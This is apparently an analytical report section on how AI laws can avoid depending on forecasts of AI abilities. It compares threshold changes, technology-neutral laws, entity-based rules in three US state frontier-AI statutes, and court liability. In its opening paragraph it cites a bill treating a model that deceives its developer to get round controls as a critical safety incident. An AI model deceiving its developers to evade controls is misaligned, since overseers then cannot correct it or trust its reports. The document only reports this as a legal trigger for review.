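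The solution is to begin some duties earlier. A developer can test for warning signs during training and isolate a model before giving it dangerous tasks. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to consider internal use would help, as would the forecasts in the EU's code, which regulators can use to see which company is likely to cross a threshold next. Incidents can serve as a second trigger. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Such an incident could start a review even if the model had passed every test. But if legislators have not named an ability and it has not yet caused an incident, only an official with discretion can act on it.

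Governments may also relax a threshold as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the limit on US government debt nearly 80 times since 1960, and the companies' frameworks suggest that AI thresholds would face similar pressure. Some changes will be justified, because people will know more about AI when a threshold is reached than they did when it was set.

A law can make it harder to change a threshold for bad reasons while still allowing good changes. It could let a regulator tighten a threshold immediately but require six months' notice to relax one. It could also forbid relaxing a threshold between a positive test and the decision that should follow, and require the regulator to publish the test results and reasons for any relaxation. Legislators could still repeal the whole rule, but only by a vote.

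## Can rules avoid depending on what AI can do?

Rules tied to an AI ability need good tests, and officials who act on the results. A government could instead try to write a law that works whatever AI becomes able to do. It could regulate harms regardless of the tool used, regulate large developers regardless of the details of their models, or leave courts to award damages after harm occurs. Each of these options requires legislators to know less about AI than a compute threshold does, but they still have to make some assumptions about it.

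### Laws that ignore the technology

A *technology-neutral* law applies the same way whatever tool people use. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses a letter, a telephone or a chatbot, so legislators don't have to predict the next tool.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows how well a law can work when it doesn't depend on what AI can do. Legislators adopted it in 2016, and its recitals call for the same protection whatever techniques a company uses. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's privacy authority banned the chatbot. ChatGPT returned a month later, after OpenAI had dealt with some of the authority's complaints, as Pagallo (2025) recounts in *LLMs meet the AI Act*. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on the models behind such chatbots for another three years.

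Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, thinks a law on technology should neither hold back innovation nor need constant revision. Legislators can achieve this by ignoring the technology, as the GDPR does. They can also regulate one technology without favouring any version of it, as with electronic signatures. Or they can require a feature, such as a website's ease of use for consumers, and word the rule so that a company can fix a product that falls short.

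The Commission wanted its 2021 definition of AI to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and planned to regulate AI's uses. Pagallo finds that this principle is missing from the final Act, which separately defines general-purpose models, general-purpose systems, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. The fear is that the EU will have to keep rewriting these definitions. It also had to replace its 2000 law on electronic money in 2009, because services such as PayPal had made that law obsolete.

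However, the neutral draft was the one that failed, because general-purpose models have no single stated purpose. Pagallo also concedes that it "remains uncertain" which drafting technique would keep the AI Act from needing frequent revision.

Someone must also decide how a broad principle applies to a new ability. Suppose a law requires lenders to treat customers fairly, and a bank starts using an AI agent that is far more persuasive than any human salesperson. Whether this is unfair depends partly on how persuasive the agent is, which a regulator or judge will have to assess. The assumption about what AI can do has then moved from the statute, where anyone can read it, into guidance and rulings. Britain's 2023 white paper proposed this approach, leaving existing regulators to apply five principles. Regulators can change guidance quickly, but two of them may reach different views of the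 same model.

Neutral laws can also depend on an act staying difficult. In many countries, anyone may photograph strangers in the street. This did little harm when identifying someone from a photo took a detective days, but software can now do it in seconds. Legislators never wrote down the assumption that identifying people would be slow, so a review of the law's wording would not find it.

Broad wording can also cover too much. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a Texas bill covering AI that affects people's access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

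### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The list of companies that spend this much changes more slowly than the list of the best models, and officials who are not engineers can follow it.

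They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise a whole bank, rather than approving one product at a time as they can with drugs, because a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Like a bank, an AI developer can create dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. It might fail to stop a spy from stealing a new training method, or it might run dozens of small models together, each below any compute threshold.

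This approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, which is hard when developers constantly modify and combine old ones. A company would regularly report any major new abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to laws that apply only once a model has a dangerous ability, because such laws give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. If the law instead depends on how much a company spends, the company has the same duties whatever it finds. This is a good argument against relying on developers to test their own models, though it is weaker when a government institute runs the tests.

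The Institute for Law & AI disagrees about what should trigger the rules. It argues that, for now, compute thresholds combined with other measures are better than thresholds based on the developer. It adds that any threshold will become obsolete, so legislators should make definitions quick and easy to update.

Three American states use both kinds of threshold. The main texts are the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They share two definitions:

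- A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- A *large frontier developer* has trained such a model, or begun to, and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates' revenue counts too, so it cannot escape by splitting itself up.

Smaller developers of frontier models must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

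| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, later amended | 6 July 2026 |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| First official advice on updating the law | By 1 January 2027 | From January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

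The laws' duties may well last longer than their definitions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three laws from an American think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators can make a company publish its own safety thresholds without forecasting what AI will be able to do, but they have to let the company choose those thresholds.

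### When a small developer catches up

DeepSeek's R1, the cheaply trained rival to OpenAI's o1, shows what the definitions can miss. The states' threshold is

10²⁶ ÷ (4.1 × 10²⁴) ≈ 24

times R1's training total, so R1 would not count as a frontier model in any of the three states, however many people downloaded it. A start-up that cheaply fine-tuned a large open model might escape too, depending on whether a court counted the computing that somebody else had used to train the original.

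New York's first version went further and also covered smaller models that a developer had trained on a larger model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra. It classed developers as large if they had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The amended text, published by the New York State Legislature, has no clause on smaller models trained in this way. The amendments gave companies a single definition across three states but removed New York's best protection against small but capable models.

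Revenue is also a slow measure. Suppose a well-funded laboratory makes its first sales in January 2027 and takes $2 billion that year. It becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2028. At METR's 129-day doubling time, AI's time horizon would meanwhile grow by a factor of

2^(365/129) ≈ 7.

A test based on planned spending, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, would probably have covered the laboratory before it sold anything.

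California's legislators wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation might then be needed. Few governments have stated the limits of an assumption about AI capabilities so openly. But the legislators did not say what evidence would show that more legislation was needed.

The yearly reassessment may not supply that evidence. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as the law's way of staying responsive. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering technical developments, other governments' thresholds, and how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law will apply. But the department's task is to ensure that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer"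 to companies with ample resources, which doesn't cover a dangerous model well behind the frontier.

Also, the department can only advise, so any change needs a new law. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. New York's regulator will be able to add some reporting duties on its own, but the statute sets the definitions. The EU has more flexibility because the Commission can designate a smaller model directly.

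Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may cover too little. They write that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, they have no "very good answer" for models behind the frontier. Strict limits on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and keep supervising the largest developers, because new dangers will probably appear there first.

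Entity-based rules therefore still rely on a proxy, because they assume that the largest companies have the most dangerous models. Caputo (2025) explains that this was reasonable while progress depended on ever larger pre-training runs, because regulators could see which companies had the scarce chips. Caputo warns that these rules will work poorly if progress stops depending on such runs. The assumption still looks sound for the newest abilities, but R1 showed that it can fail within months.

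### Leaving it to the courts

Under liability law, legislators may not need to mention AI at all. Someone suffers harm and sues, and a court decides whether the developer or user was careless. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm.

Suppose a $1 million filter would have removed a 1 in 100 chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so the developer should have added the filter.

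The standard rises as technology improves. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. No statute required radios and few tug owners supplied them, but in 1932 Hand's court held the owner liable because a cheap and useful device was available. A court could apply the same reasoning to a new AI safeguard before legislators require it.

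Liability needs less foresight because a court judges one event after it has happened, with evidence of what the AI system did. It also gives developers, who know their models best, a reason to look for dangers. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability has an advantage when companies know more than regulators, but works poorly when companies cannot pay for the harm they cause or victims are unlikely to sue.

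Courts still have to assume something about what AI can do, because the probability in Hand's formula depends on what a sensible developer should have expected its model to do. If nobody could have foreseen an ability, the developer may owe nothing. EU product liability law does not require proof of carelessness, but a manufacturer can usually escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. It was unclear whether software was a product under the original 1985 law, but it is one under the revised version, which national governments must apply by 9 December 2026.

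The size of the harm creates a different problem. Suppose a company worth $2 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage this year.

Expected harm: $100 billion ÷ 1,000 = $100 million

Most the company can expect to pay: $2 billion ÷ 1,000 = $2 million

The threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to spend up to $2 million on prevention, though society would gain from spending up to $100 million. A government could make developers buy insurance, but insurers would have to estimate the risk to set a price, so the rule would still depend on a forecast.

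Money is also a poor remedy for irreversible harm such as a pandemic, and the victims might never find the person who started it. If that person had used an open model and removed its safeguards, a court would have to decide how much blame belonged to the original developer.

Legislators can weaken liability further. Under one bill in the Illinois General Assembly, developers that had met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol would be liable for the most serious harms only if they had acted intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. The three state laws on frontier AI leave victims' existing rights unchanged, and could help them in court, because a developer's published risk assessments are evidence of what it foresaw.

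### Durability, predictability and speed

| | Neutral laws | Entity-based rules | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining assumption | AI causes harm in ways the old wording covers | The largest companies have the most dangerous models | Developers can foresee what their models will do |
| Durability | Often decades | Probably years, until small developers catch up | Often decades |
| Predictability for companies | Low until a regulator or court rules | High, since a company knows its revenue | Low until courts have decided similar cases |
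| Speed of response | Weeks or months, if a regulator has the power to act | Fast for companies already covered, but others may need a new law | Usually years, and only after harm |

The most durable laws are also the least predictable, because legislators make them last by leaving the hard questions for others to decide. A company that wants to know today what it must do will prefer a revenue threshold, even if that threshold will need changing.

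Speed matters most when the harm is severe. Suppose a new AI agent can empty bank accounts by imitating customers' voices. Doing so is already fraud or theft under neutral laws, and banks can sue later for much of what they lose, so those laws are worth having even if nobody foresaw the agent. If the agent could instead help a novice make a biological weapon, criminal law and the courts would mostly act too late. Entity-based rules could require precautions in time, but only from the developers they covered. A government would still have to notice when a smaller developer was about to reach the same ability.
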